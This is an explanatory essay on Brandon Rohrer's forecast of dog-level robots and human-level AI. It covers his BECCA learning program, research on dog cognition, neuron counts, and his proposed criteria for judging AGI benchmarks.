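# Dog-level robots in ten years, human-level AI in twenty: the forecast and how to judge it

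## The forecast and the robot project behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that take intelligence in people and animals. Forecasts of when machines will match people are nearly as old as the field. In an interview with Sander Olson around 2011, Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, New Mexico, said he hoped for a robot with a dog's intelligence within ten years, one that would take general commands in plain English. He thought human-level AI might come within twenty years, but called that far more uncertain. Rohrer had built a working program called BECCA, which he wanted to use to let robots learn from their own experience.

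Human-level AI loosely means AI that can do what people can do across the board, but more precise definitions vary. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines it as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a definition borrowed from a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for a machine that can handle a wide range of problems, including new ones. A machine could do that without being human-level, just as a dog copes with many situations it has never met. Many people nevertheless use AGI to mean human-level AI. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, define it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities on any task, and they add that academics have not agreed on what would qualify.

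Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" while looking for a book title, according to TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*. Goertzel later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. The book appeared in 2005, and Goertzel started a conference series under the same name in 2006. Rohrer presented BECCA at the 2011 conference.

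### Four statements of different strength

Rohrer told Olson four things about the future, and he did not commit himself to them equally.

| What he spoke of | His word | Horizon | Date, counting from about 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that can search for an object and retrieve it | "thrilled" | 5 years | about 2016 |
| A robot with a dog's intelligence | "thrilled" | 10 years | about 2021 |
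| Human-level AI | "may" | 20 years | about 2031 |
| Human-level AI | "bet" | 50 years | about 2061 |

"Thrilled" expresses a wish and gives no probability. If anything, it suggests a result better than the speaker expects, since people are seldom thrilled by what they took for granted. "May" makes a claim about the world, but a very weak one that a one-in-ten chance would justify. Only "bet", which Rohrer kept for the longest horizon, commits him to thinking an event more likely than not. The short version of his forecast, dog-level robots in ten years and human-level AI in twenty, combines the wish with the possibility and omits the one prediction he was willing to bet on.

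The introduction to the interview presents this hope as a belief. 33rd Square's *BECCA, Biologically-Inspired AI* (2012), a blog post that repeats the introduction almost word for word, says Rohrer believes that an AI with "a canine level of intelligence" could arrive within ten years. The phrase "could happen" is still a hedge, so even the introduction doesn't make a firm prediction of dog-level robots by 2021. The same post quotes Rohrer in a tone much closer to his answers in the interview. He hoped that BECCA would one day help robots do everything he could do, including talking with people, climbing mountains, cleaning the kitchen and building other robots, but he would "be happy" with a robot as smart as a dog.

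It is less clear what Rohrer meant by a dog's intelligence. A machine could match a dog in its range of abilities, in its usefulness in a dog's jobs, or in the impression it makes on people. "As smart as a dog" sounds like a claim about abilities. The condition about plain English sounds more like a claim about usefulness, because a working dog is useful when it does what its handler asks. On that reading, Rohrer wanted a machine that would surpass a dog in one respect, since no dog follows arbitrary English sentences.

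The interview is undated. It was published by 17 January 2012, when 33rd Square reused its introduction. Its earliest possible date is less certain, but Rohrer's public work on BECCA was concentrated in 2011, with a university talk in April, the AGI conference in August, and the Sandia project's final report in September. The evidence supports only "about 2011", so every deadline in the table could be off by a year or so.

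Olson's interview mentions ten-year predictions by four other researchers: Goertzel, Voss, J. Storrs Hall and Itamar Arel, who worked on a rival learning system called DeSTIN. By the same reckoning, those predictions fell due about 2021. Goertzel has since told TechRadar that he expects human-level AGI in another three to five years. Rohrer's forecast was more cautious, since it allowed twenty years and said only "may." He also answered a questionnaire from Alexander Kruel, who began questioning researchers about AI in 2011, according to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. Rohrer gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2032, which fits his "may" about 2031 fairly well.

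### Robots to direct rather than drive

Sandia National Laboratories' *Final report for LDRD project 11-0783* (2011) describes a project with a military purpose, stated in its subtitle as "directed robots for increased military manpower effectiveness". Nearly all military ground robots of the time were teleoperated, so a soldier had to steer each one from a distance and could attend to nothing else. Such a robot may keep the soldier out of danger, but the army still needs one person per machine. The project's goal was for soldiers to train the robots and give them high-level commands instead of driving them, so that one soldier could run a group of robots or do other work.

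The comparison with a dog is natural enough because a handler does not move a dog's legs. He trains it beforehand and tells it what he wants, and the dog works out the rest on ground that neither of them has seen. Robots could not do this. In *Robots in the Wild*, his April talk at the University of New Mexico, Rohrer (2011) granted that robots were good at spot-welding car bodies and at vacuuming, where the surroundings are predictable and the task is known. But he said that robots tend to fail, "sometimes spectacularly", when they have to learn a task somewhere unfamiliar.

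The project drew on two models developed at Sandia. The Sandia Cognitive Framework, based on cognitive psychology, was to cover motivation and attention. BECCA, short for Brain-Emulating Cognition and Control Architecture, was to cover perception, movement and concept formation. Rohrer admitted that the name was optimistic. In *An Implemented Architecture for Feature Creation and General Reinforcement Learning*, Rohrer (2011) wanted a program that performs like a brain, but did not claim that brains compute as BECCA does.

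Rohrer also chose a broad approach, solving many easy problems with a single program and hoping that it would scale up to hard ones. Another route to a general learning machine is to start with a hard, narrow problem such as chess and hope that the solution generalises. In *Implementation of an Embodied General Reinforcement Learner on a Serial Link Manipulator*, Malone, Rohrer and colleagues give a worker ant as an example of what the broad approach might produce.

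### How BECCA learned

BECCA is a reinforcement learning program, which means it learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without being shown the right ones. After it acts, it receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that raised the number. Rohrer's program started with no text and no knowledge of the world, whereas the large language models behind today's chatbots start from text. Such a model analyses a very large amount of writing and computes how probable each possible next word is, as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni explained in a conversation published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

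At each time step, BECCA takes in a reward between −1 and 1 and a list of observations, each a number between 0 and 1. It puts out a list of actions, also numbers between 0 and 1. It starts with only the lengths of the lists, and no information about which numbers come from a camera, which come from a bump sensor, or what any action does. *BECCA* (Rohrer, 2012), the fullest account of the program, describes two halves that run together, a feature creator and a reinforcement learner.

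The feature creator first sorts inputs into groups by how often they are active together. Its measure of correlation is deliberately asymmetric. For example, if a robot has a bump sensor and a sensor for nearby walls, the wall sensor is on whenever the bump sensor fires, so BECCA gives the bump a strong correlation with the wall. But the wall sensor is often on without any bump, so the correlation in the other direction is weak. BECCA ignores times when both inputs are inactive. Once the correlation between two inputs passes a threshold, they start a group, and BECCA adds more inputs as long as their average correlation with the group's members stays high enough.

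Within each group, BECCA then looks for recurring patterns, called features. Each feature is a unit vector, which represents a direction in the space of the group's inputs. If a new input points too far away from every stored direction, BECCA stores it as a new feature. If it lies close to an existing feature, that feature becomes active and suppresses the others in its group. BECCA also feeds active features back in as new inputs, so it can build features from other features. Rohrer's drawing of this process goes from single pixels to short line segments, then to curves and whole objects, but it is an illustration rather than a result.

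The reinforcement learner works on these features. It picks the most active one to attend to, and keeps a fading trace of the last few as working memory. Its model of the world is a table of cause-and-effect pairs. The cause is what was in working memory, together with the action just taken; the effect is the feature that came next. If a similar pair is already in the table, BECCA adds one to its count and moves its stored reward towards the reward just received. Otherwise it writes a new line. (In the 2011 version the rewards sat in a separate map of features; by 2012 each pair carried its own.)

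To choose an action, BECCA compares its present situation with all the causes in the table and predicts what is likely to follow. In the 2011 version each stored effect enters the prediction with the weight

log(count + 1) × similarity(cause, working memory)

so that a pair counts for more if BECCA has seen it often and if its cause resembles the present. The logarithm keeps very common pairs from drowning out the rest. BECCA looks for the prediction with the highest expected reward and takes the action attached to it. On a fixed fraction of steps it does something random instead, because a program that only repeats what has worked will never find anything better. With enough pairs in the table it can also link several end to end, and so plan a route to a reward some steps away.

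A small simulation in the 2011 paper shows how fast BECCA learned. BECCA could pan a virtual camera along a mural, a white field with a black bar, and earned reward for pointing it at one region in the centre. Each of the image's 5 × 5 pixels gave two numbers, its brightness and the complement, and these 50 numbers plus eight possible movements made 58 dimensions. After about 6,000 time steps the average reward had roughly doubled and the camera mostly stayed on the rewarded region. BECCA spent more than nine-tenths of that time learning features, and most of it waiting for correlations to grow strong enough to start a group. Rohrer called the task trivial, but pointed out that a problem with 58 dimensions was very hard or infeasible for many learning methods of the day.

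### What it could do by 2012

Rohrer developed BECCA on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. He began with a trivially easy one and refined the program until it performed adequately, by which he meant somewhere between chance and the best possible performance. Then he retested it on every earlier task and added a slightly harder one. The series was meant to lead to search and retrieve, which means fetching an object on request. He cared more about how many tasks BECCA could do than about excellence at any of them.

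Rohrer's list of results from 2012 starts with a task on a line of nine positions, where BECCA earned reward for staying in one of them and reached optimal performance. Next came a 5 × 5 grid with one good square and one bad, and then the camera task in one and two dimensions. BECCA also built features from photographs and public radio recordings without being given a goal. On real hardware, an older version drove a mobile robot around a laboratory and earned reward alternately for finding low-contrast and high-contrast views. Rohrer called this "hiding" and "seeking", although the robot had nobody to hide from or look for. Another robot learned to block its camera's view with its own hand, which he presented as a primitive first step towards hand-eye coordination.

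The most instructive tests used a robot arm with seven joints. Malone and colleagues started with the elbow alone. They divided its range into ten positions and gave a reward of 10 for the middle one, −10 for either end and −1 elsewhere. BECCA needed about 3,000 moves on average to learn this. At two seconds a move, learning one position for one joint would take 1.7 hours, so they did most of the training in simulation and then moved the result to the arm.

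BECCA began to have trouble when the task involved two joints. With ten positions per joint, the arm had 100 possible states, and the command to it had grown from 8 on-off switches to 16. That raised the number of combinations of state and command from 2,560 to more than 6.5 million. Trying each of them once on the real arm would take about five months nonstop. After about 5,000 moves, BECCA's reward swung between 500 and 1,500 per hundred moves, out of a maximum of 2,000. It had largely found the right position for one joint but still missed it too often with the other.

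Malone and colleagues extended the work to three joints by picking 50 arm postures at random and linking the nearby ones into a map, a standard technique in robot planning. BECCA then only had to choose which neighbouring posture to move to, and it reached a high reward in about 900 moves. A version without the map, with only 27 states, was still doing worse after 7,000 moves. The comparison is not quite even, because the versions without a map also had more possible commands. This is the 50-state arm task in Rohrer's list, and he notes that most of the learning was again done in simulation.

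Some of the credit for BECCA's success belongs to the people who made its map of postures. Rohrer himself had argued in the 2011 paper that when a human designer picks the useful features for a learning program, any comparison is really with the team of program and designer. Malone and colleagues say they hoped for a program that could learn in any environment, but that realistically someone has to engineer the states and actions with care, or learning takes too long. An army that wants robots for unfamiliar places can't prepare a map of 50 suitable choices for each place.

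The same experiments came closest to the project's idea of training a robot instead of driving it. A person watched the arm and gave reward by hand when its elbow was in the middle of three positions, sometimes withholding the reward to imitate a careless trainer. BECCA still learned the position in about 50 moves. This was a real but very small success, and the method resembles dog training. The results don't include the other half of the idea, which was telling the robot what to do. Every task in the 2012 list set the goal through reward, and none involved an instruction in words.

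Rohrer concluded that BECCA "still falls far short of its intended purpose", but said it had no built-in limitation that would rule out getting there. Its few assumptions imposed no such limit, but that is little reassurance after the arm experiments, where a second joint was enough to hold the program back.

He kept working on it after leaving Sandia. *Becca 6 Chase Demo* (Rohrer, 2015), a blog post from his time at Microsoft, presented a simulated robot puppy that learned to chase a ball around a simulated room. The puppy could move forwards and backwards and spin either way, but at first it could not tell near from far or left from right. Whenever its mouth touched the ball, the ball vanished and a new one appeared somewhere else. The puppy learned through curiosity and by repeating what had worked, and it "got pretty good" by the time it was a couple of weeks old.

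A real puppy a few months old does this too, but it has to pick the ball out from everything else it sees, keep its footing on a slippery floor, and notice when its owner has only pretended to throw. The simulated puppy was given the ball's direction and distance as inputs. It also didn't bring the ball back to anyone. At that point, about a year remained before the date by which Rohrer would have been thrilled to see a robot search and retrieve.

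## What a dog can do

Unlike Rohrer's simulated puppy, a real dog loses sight of a ball that rolls under the sofa and has to keep looking for it. Experimenters have tested this and many other abilities in dogs for over a century. They have found that dogs are very good at reading people but poor at working out which of several crossed strings has food on the end.

The broadest comparison is *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018), a review of dogs alongside wolves, cats, hyenas, chimpanzees, dolphins, horses and pigeons. It covers most of the abilities that a dog-level machine might have to match, several of which are still in dispute.

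### Hidden objects, places and events

Object permanence is the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget described six stages in which children acquire it, and *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* sets them out. At Stage 4, an infant can find an object after watching someone hide it in one place. At Stage 5, the infant can keep track of an object while watching someone move it through several hiding places.

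Stage 6 is invisible displacement. The experimenter puts a toy in a container while the child watches, moves the container behind a screen, secretly takes the toy out there, and then shows the child the empty container. *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds' Search Performance* explains that to search behind the screen, the child has to keep the toy in mind and infer where it came out. Children pass this test at 18 to 24 months.

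Dogs do well when they can watch the object move. Early experimenters credited them with Stage 6 too, and Gagnon and Doré reported it in eight-week-old puppies, but according to Lea and Osthaus, researchers have since grown more doubtful. Dogs do worse when the toy moves unseen inside a container, and small changes in procedure, especially in how the people in the room behave, can alter the result. Most of the recent experimenters think successful dogs have learned an association and do not picture where the toy went. For example, a dog that has learned to search wherever the container stopped will sometimes find the toy without having worked out where it was.

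Miller and colleagues replaced the usual container with a beam that had a box at each end. The dog watched a treat go into one box, the beam turned about its centre, and the dog chose a box. Some dogs chose correctly even when they had to wait first, which Miller's group took as evidence that they had kept the treat in mind. The usual apparatus may also make the task harder, since Müller and colleagues found that dogs did worse with a carrying device even when they could watch the whole move. In a review, however, Jaakkola credits only great apes with understanding invisible displacement. A dog standard can fairly require a machine to find things it has seen someone hide, but also requiring success at invisible displacement would demand something that most dogs may be unable to do.

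Dogs' long-term memory for places is better than their working memory. Macpherson and Roberts tested dogs in a radial maze, in which several arms lead out from a centre and the animal has to keep track of the ones it has visited. They found that dogs could hold only a few locations in working memory. Over longer periods, dogs can remember which objects belong in which place. They can also reach a familiar place by a route they have never taken, even blindfolded, though with some error.

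Memory for events is harder to test, because dogs can't describe what they remember. *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs* (Fugazza and colleagues, 2020) tested dogs that had learned a command to repeat whatever they had just done. The owner sat down somewhere familiar and ignored the dog until it did something of its own accord, such as jumping on the sofa. The owner then called the dog over and unexpectedly gave the command. The dog had no reason to memorise its action at the time, so a correct repetition suggests that it remembered the event.

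*Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* reports that 70% of the dogs could repeat their earlier action on command in a single trial when delays were short, and that performance fell as the delays grew. Forgetting may not fully explain the decline, because "Repeat" becomes a vague request once the dog has done other things since the jump.

### Holding back

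Dogs are often bad at inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an obvious or habitual response. To reach food behind a fence, a dog may first have to move away from it, and a dog close to the fence frequently fails to do so. Lea and Osthaus attribute this to proximity error, in which a nearby reward captures the dog's attention and the dog heads straight for it. Dogs make the same error in tests with strings. They will pull a single string that leads directly to a treat, but tend to fail when several strings lie at an angle or cross.

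Dogs also perseverate: they keep taking a path that used to work when they need a new one. They can learn to walk round an obstacle by watching a person do it. Müller and colleagues found that dogs with more self-control did better at solving physical problems.

### Following a point and copying an action

In the usual pointing test, a person points at one of two or more containers and the dog chooses one to search for food. Dogs in very different societies can follow many kinds of pointing. *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* reports average scores of 76% in Germany, 70% in Mongolia and 67% in Madagascar, all better than chance. Dogs scored 68% in Peru and 59% in Vanuatu, neither reliably better than chance, but only eight Peruvian dogs gave usable results. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

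Emily Bray and her collaborators tested 375 eight-week-old puppies to see how early dogs can follow human gestures. The puppies came from Canine Companions, an organisation that breeds service dogs, and had spent little time one-to-one with people, according to the University of Arizona. They followed gestures well, and the researchers found no evidence that the puppies needed to learn how. Using the puppies' pedigrees, the researchers estimated that genes explained more than 40% of the variation in how well they followed pointing. This figure describes differences among these puppies, so it does not mean that 40% of the skill is inborn.

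Some of this success has a simpler explanation. *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?* points out that the experimenter's finger stayed close to the right container while the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed by going to whatever was near the hand, without taking the gesture as a message. Wolf puppies that attend to the gesture do about as well in this version of the task, and so do goats. Whether dogs treat pointing as communication was still an open question when ManyDogs, an international group of laboratories, made it the subject of their first joint study, which *Data from ManyDogs 1* documents.

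Part of the dog's advantage seems to be its willingness to pay attention. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Dogs* (Salomons, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies and found the dogs more attracted to people and better at reading their gestures. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues, 2009) found that wolves took longer to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler, and that the wolf pups also bit the handler. *Dogs outperform cats* (Salamon, Uccheddu and colleagues, 2023) reports that cats in the laboratory made far fewer choices than dogs and lost interest as the trials went on. When an animal makes no choice, it gets no score, even if it understood the gesture.

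Experience also affects whether dogs follow a pointing gesture. *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity* reports that pups were the most likely to follow a nearby point, while juveniles mostly did not follow it. Adults that had followed a point and found food were more likely to follow the next one.

Dogs can also copy people, within limits. In a method called "Do as I Do", a trainer teaches a dog to repeat, on a signal, whatever a person has just demonstrated. During training the dog already knows all the actions, so it only has to pick the right one. New actions are harder to copy. A highly trained assistance dog studied by Topál and colleagues coped when a new action resembled an old one, such as carrying an object from one place to another, but faltered when the behaviour was completely new. Fugazza and Miklósi had stronger results. Their dogs learned new actions and sequences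 faster by this method, though they did not claim that the dogs learned them at once.

Human infants keep copying a pointless step in a demonstration. In an experiment by Johnston and colleagues, about 70% of the dogs copied such steps at first, then did so less and less. Johnston's group doubted that the dogs were imitating at all and thought they might be using the person's movements as a cue, so the decline may not be a sign of good sense. Most research on dogs prompts similar disputes, and not all of them have gone against the dogs. *Popperian Dogs*, a 2026 review, argues that practical reasoning explains some behaviour of some pet dogs better than association does.

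### Names for things

Rohrer wanted a robot that takes commands in plain English, so how well dogs understand words matters to his comparison. Most dogs readily learn commands for a single action, such as "sit" or "down". Learning that a word stands for a particular object is much rarer. *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* confirms that most dogs do not learn a vocabulary of object names, and that researchers call the few that do "gifted word learners".

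Rico and Chaser, both border collies, are the best-known examples. Chaser learned more than 1,000 names. Rico knew fewer, but he could also work out what a new name referred to, as *How two word-trained dogs integrate pointing and naming* recounts. When the experimenters asked him for a "Sirikid", a word he had never heard, he picked out the one unknown toy among several familiar ones. Young children learn words by the same kind of exclusion, which psychologists call fast mapping. Researchers dispute whether Rico was doing what children do, as *Two-Item Sentence Comprehension by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* acknowledges. A dog might also fetch the new toy because new toys are attractive.

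More recently, *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten gifted dogs could learn names that nobody was teaching them. In one condition, the owner named two new toys while showing them to the dog and playing with it. In the other, the dog only overheard its owner discussing two new toys with someone else. The dogs heard each name for a total of eight minutes over several short sessions. The toys then went into another room, and the owner asked for them by name.

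Seven of the ten dogs learned the names both directly and by overhearing them, according to *How dogs learn by overhearing*, a release from Vetmeduni, the veterinary university in Vienna. In the first test trials, they were right 80% of the time with names they had learned directly and 100% with names they had overheard. With so few dogs, this difference isn't good evidence that overhearing works better.

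In a second experiment, the owner showed the dog a toy, hid it in a bucket, and only then named it. Most dogs still learned the name. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they could do this as long as their favourite person was looking at the hiding place. Their skill with words therefore seems to draw on dogs' ordinary skill at watching people.

Gifted dogs also remember what they learn. In *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024) tested five of them on 12 toy names two years after the dogs had learned them, and the dogs still knew between three and nine. None of this means that dogs understand English. A dog that can fetch 1,000 objects by name would still not understand a request for the smaller of two hammers from whichever shed was open.

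### Outside the laboratory

In nearly all of these tests, the dog answers by walking across a flat floor to the right place. The tests don't score the walking itself, which a robot's designers can't take for granted. They also don't measure how well a dog can follow its handler over rubble or through thick undergrowth, although a working dog would be of little use without that ability. Most experiments fit in a room, whereas feral dogs can have home ranges of up to 70 square kilometres.

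Smell gets little attention given how important it is to dogs. Dogs can tell which way a trail runs and, under some conditions, can distinguish identical twins. They can learn to group quite different odours into one category. They also seem to form an idea of what they are smelling, since Bräuer and Belger found that dogs reacted when a trail led to something other than what they had smelled. In some tests, however, dogs followed a person's pointing rather than their own sense of smell.

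Dogs can also learn quickly. Most of the gifted dogs learned a toy's name after eight minutes of hearing it, while BECCA needed about 3,000 moves to learn one position of a robot's elbow. The comparison is not quite fair, because BECCA started from nothing and the dogs had lived for years among people and toys. But those years are part of what makes a dog useful. Unlike a program, which can be wiped and run again from the same starting point, a dog has to fit everything it learns in with what it already knows, and it keeps its bad habits along with the good ones. Dogs that grow up in restricted surroundings later do worse at solving problems.

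Finally, dogs form attachments to particular people. A dog that faces an impossible task may look to its owner for help, though wolves do this too. Dogs tend to behave submissively towards people in visible distress, but Macpherson and Roberts found no evidence that dogs would fetch help for a person in danger. In the five-country study, the strength of a dog's relationship with its owner made no significant difference to how well it followed a pointing gesture.

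### Which dog?

Individual dogs differ a great deal, and not only in the number of words they know. MacLean and colleagues gave dogs and chimpanzees a battery of tests. Dogs that did well on one cooperative task tended to do well on the others, as human infants do, but the chimpanzees showed no such pattern. So some dogs seem to be generally better than others at working with people. Training also matters, and highly trained dogs sometimes outperform ordinary pets on physical problems.

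Dogs bred for a job can't always do it. Bray told AKC, the American Kennel Club's site, that probably only 50 to 60 percent of the puppies in her study would succeed as service dogs. Gifted word learners are even rarer. Six of the nine in *Sound quality impacts dogs' ability to recognize and respond to playback words* were border collies, as is Miso, a Canadian dog that knows about 200 toy names according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But not every border collie is gifted, and some gifted dogs are other breeds.

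Most experiments use pets and working dogs, which are a minority of the world's 400 million to 1.2 billion dogs. Lea and Osthaus note that the great majority are village dogs, which live around people and get their food partly from them and partly by scavenging. A robot that matched a village dog would be very good at looking after itself but might not obey any orders, while one that matched Chaser would know far more object names than almost any dog alive. Forecasters of dog-level robots therefore have to specify which kind of dog they mean. An ordinary adult pet would be a reasonable standard for general abilities, and a fully trained working dog for a particular job.

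It also matters what "dog-level" is supposed to mean. Lea and Osthaus deliberately avoided ranking species on a single scale of intelligence, which people often seem to picture with insects near the bottom, dogs somewhere in the middle and people at the top. Their results would make such a ranking difficult. Dogs learn by association much as other vertebrates do. They are better than chimpanzees at following a human point, but some seals and dolphins are better still. Chimpanzees and dolphins are better than dogs at imitation, and pigeons are better at finding their way home over long distances.

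Physical problems are the dog's weakest area. Benson-Amram and colleagues gave a puzzle box to 140 animals from 39 carnivore species. All three brown bears solved it at least once in their first three attempts, as did six of seven coatis, which are relatives of the raccoon. None of the three wolves did. The study included no domestic dogs, so we can only guess their score from that of wolves, their closest relatives.

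Lea and Osthaus found no case for treating dogs as exceptional. They think a dog's mind is about what one would expect from a domesticated carnivore whose ancestors hunted in groups. The evidence is firmer in some areas than in others, and on understanding what others can see, they rank chimpanzees below dogs in one summary in their review and above them in another. But if they are broadly right, a machine that matched a dog would have matched one particular mix of strengths and weaknesses rather than passed a general milestone that puts it ahead of cats and pigs.

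### Why counting neurons doesn't settle it

Counting brain cells might seem a firmer measure. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) counted neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, in eight species of carnivore. They dissolved one half of the brain in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remained, then counted nuclei in small samples of the liquid. They used a stain that marks neurons to find what proportion of the nuclei came from neurons, and doubled the result to cover both halves.

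| Animal | Body weight | Weight of cortex | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.5 kg | 24 g | 250 million |
| Raccoon (average of two) | 6.2 kg | 24 g | 438 million |
| Small mixed-breed dog | 7.5 kg | 46 g | 429 million |
| Golden retriever | 32 kg | 85 g | 627 million |
| Brown bear | 350 kg | 222 g | 251 million |

The two dogs averaged 528 million neurons, about twice as many as the cat. The usual estimate for people is about 16 billion, some thirty times the dogs' average. The samples are very small, at two dogs and one cat, and the retriever had nearly 50% more neurons than the smaller dog.

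Jardim-Messeder and colleagues think that more cortical neurons probably mean a more capable animal, and they predict that dogs of these sizes are more flexible thinkers than cats. They acknowledge that nobody had yet compared the two species systematically. But the number of neurons is at best a rough guide to what an animal can do. In their table, the brown bear has no more cortical neurons than the cat, yet all three bears in the puzzle-box study succeeded. Brain size is also a poor guide to the number of neurons, since the raccoon's cortex weighs as much as the cat's but has far more neurons.

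Turning a neuron count into a computing requirement is harder still. Someone who wanted to imitate a cortex cell by cell might start with a sum like this:

operations per second = neurons × connections per neuron × signals per connection per second × operations per signal

The count supplies only the first of the four numbers. If each of the other three is uncertain by a factor of ten, the answer is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which is the difference between one computer and a building full of them. The calculation also leaves out the cerebellum, which contains about three-quarters of a dog's neurons and helps to coordinate movement. A robot that has to cross rough ground needs something to do that job.

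Even a perfect calculation would only give the computing power needed to copy a dog's brain. A program that produced the same behaviour in another way might need far less or far more. A computer with enough power would still need the right program, just as a dog's brain needs the right connections and a puppyhood in which to form them.

### Three meanings of "dog-level"

A machine is dog-level in its ability profile if it does about as well as a particular kind of dog on each of a list of tasks. This is the most demanding meaning of "dog-level", and it depends heavily on the list. A list drawn only from laboratory studies will include many tasks with pointing and hidden toys but leave out searching through rubble.

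A machine is dog-level in usefulness if it does a dog's job well enough for a handler to use it in the dog's place. It can have wheels and navigate by laser instead of smell, and it doesn't need abilities the job never requires. But jobs can be more demanding than they look. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* describes guiding a blind person as joint action, in which dog and person each give and accept information. By that description, a machine that only avoided obstacles would do only part of a guide dog's job.

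In the third meaning, people who meet the machine respond to it as they would to a dog, or judge it to be as clever as one. This is the easiest to achieve, but it is the least reliable guide to ability, because people can misjudge even real dogs. *Two-Item Sentence Comprehension by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* notes that owners report their dogs understand words very well, but most dogs do not learn the names of objects.

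A machine on wheels might know 5,000 object names, several times as many as Chaser, but get stuck among the furniture in a cluttered room. Its ability profile would show it beating every dog at one task and failing at any task that requires it to get somewhere. An average could hide that failure. If the machine scored five times as well as a dog on names and half as well on nine other tasks, its average would be 0.95, compared with 1 for a dog. Each ability in the profile therefore has to be judged separately. An ordinary dog knows hardly any object names, so knowing 4,000 more than Chaser doesn't make up for being unable to cross a room.

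The machine's usefulness depends on the job. It could replace a dog that barks when someone comes to the door, and could also announce who it was. It could not fetch a shoe from the far side of the room or guide anyone through the room. It would be useless to the soldiers in Rohrer's project, who needed robots that could work on unfamiliar ground.

People's impressions of the robot would depend on what they saw it do. A visitor who sat at a table with it and held up one object after another might think it much cleverer than a dog, but would probably be less impressed after watching it try to get past a chair.

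## Rohrer's tests for a machine that acts in the world

In March 2008, journalists formed just this kind of impression of a robot arm that could put pegs into the right holes of a child's shape-sorting toy. Gizmodo's *At Last We Have Artificially Intelligent Puppies* called the program behind it the most sophisticated artificial intelligence in the world and "as smart as your average puppy". Patel made the same comparison for Engadget in *Researchers claim to have developed robotic AI on par with a puppy*. If the journalists were right, Rohrer's hope of about 2011 was already half met three years earlier.

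The robot came from COSPAL, an EU-funded project led by Linköping University in Sweden, and the comparison to a puppy appeared in an article of 21 March, *New breed of cognitive robot... a puppy?* (2008). Nobody told the robot what to do with the puzzle. It tried pegs in holes while an operator pressed one button for a success and another for a mistake. Michael Felsberg, the project's coordinator, said this was "much like training a child or a puppy", but he was describing the training, not the robot's resulting ability. He compared the robot's level to that of a child of two or three, and he doubted that we would see the adult equivalent in our lifetimes. Six days after the first article, *Robotic minds think alike?* (2008) quoted him on how closely the robot's learning resembled that of his 11-month-old son.

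The project had promised something more modest. According to its record on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the finished system would solve various shape-sorter puzzles by itself after an initial training phase. The record mentions no animal. *A COSPAL Subsystem* (Felsberg, Forssén and colleagues, 2005) describes an early version that had four built-in behaviours and worked on a simulated puzzle. The paper calls programming a robot to solve such a puzzle trivial, and describes the difficulty as getting the robot to find out how by itself. *Exploratory Learning Structure in Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Felsberg, Wiklund and colleagues, 2007) still had no final results. According to the 2008 articles, the robot could place pegs to within 2 millimetres and 2 degrees, and an arm could copy a person's movement past obstacles after as few as 20 to 60 observations.

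These are real achievements, but without a task that both the arm and a puppy could attempt, "as smart as a puppy" meant little more than that the training sounded familiar. Nobody tested a puppy on the puzzle, which it would fail because it has no hands. The arm couldn't walk to the container, so it would fail the pointing tests that eight-week-old puppies pass.

### Why Rohrer wanted a benchmark

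In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* (2010), Rohrer tried to make such comparisons more rigorous. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. People sometimes asked AGI researchers what they were trying to do and how they would know when they had done it, and Rohrer admitted that the field had no answer yet. Choosing a benchmark would answer both questions, because a benchmark implies a goal and a measure of success.

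A shared test would also settle arguments. Without one, researchers could only speculate about what their own and others' programs might eventually do, and Rohrer thought they naturally overrated the tools they had helped build. He had seen from the Netflix Prize and the driverless-car races run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, how much effort a well-defined challenge could attract, though he noted that several million dollars in prize money could help too.

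Another of his reasons was that, with a good benchmark, researchers might not need to extrapolate their work to a goal 10 or 50 years away. They could each try to raise their score instead. He recognised that this would take a good deal of confidence in the benchmark, since it would guide a whole field. A year or so later, he did give Olson a timeline, hoping for ten years but betting on fifty.

Rohrer didn't expect everyone to agree on one test. Psychologists still dispute what IQ tests measure, and people tend to favour measures they do well on. He expected AGI researchers to feel the same temptation, so he recommended choosing several benchmarks that many of them would find useful.

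### Seven criteria

Rohrer's first criterion is fitness, which means that a high score should mean the right problem has been solved. He imagines a company that cares about safety and judges itself by the number of injuries its employees report. The surest way to get a perfect score is for nobody to work, because the measure leaves out other things the company wants, such as staying in business.

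Reward can mislead in the same way. Rohrer notes that rats sometimes outperform people at weighing risk and reward. Suppose, for example, that a green light comes on at random 75% of the time and a red light the rest, and each correct guess earns a reward. A rat that always picks green will be right 75% of the time. A person who looks for a pattern, and picks green on three guesses out of four, will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). On a benchmark that counted only reward, a machine that behaved like the rat could therefore score higher than one that behaved like the person.

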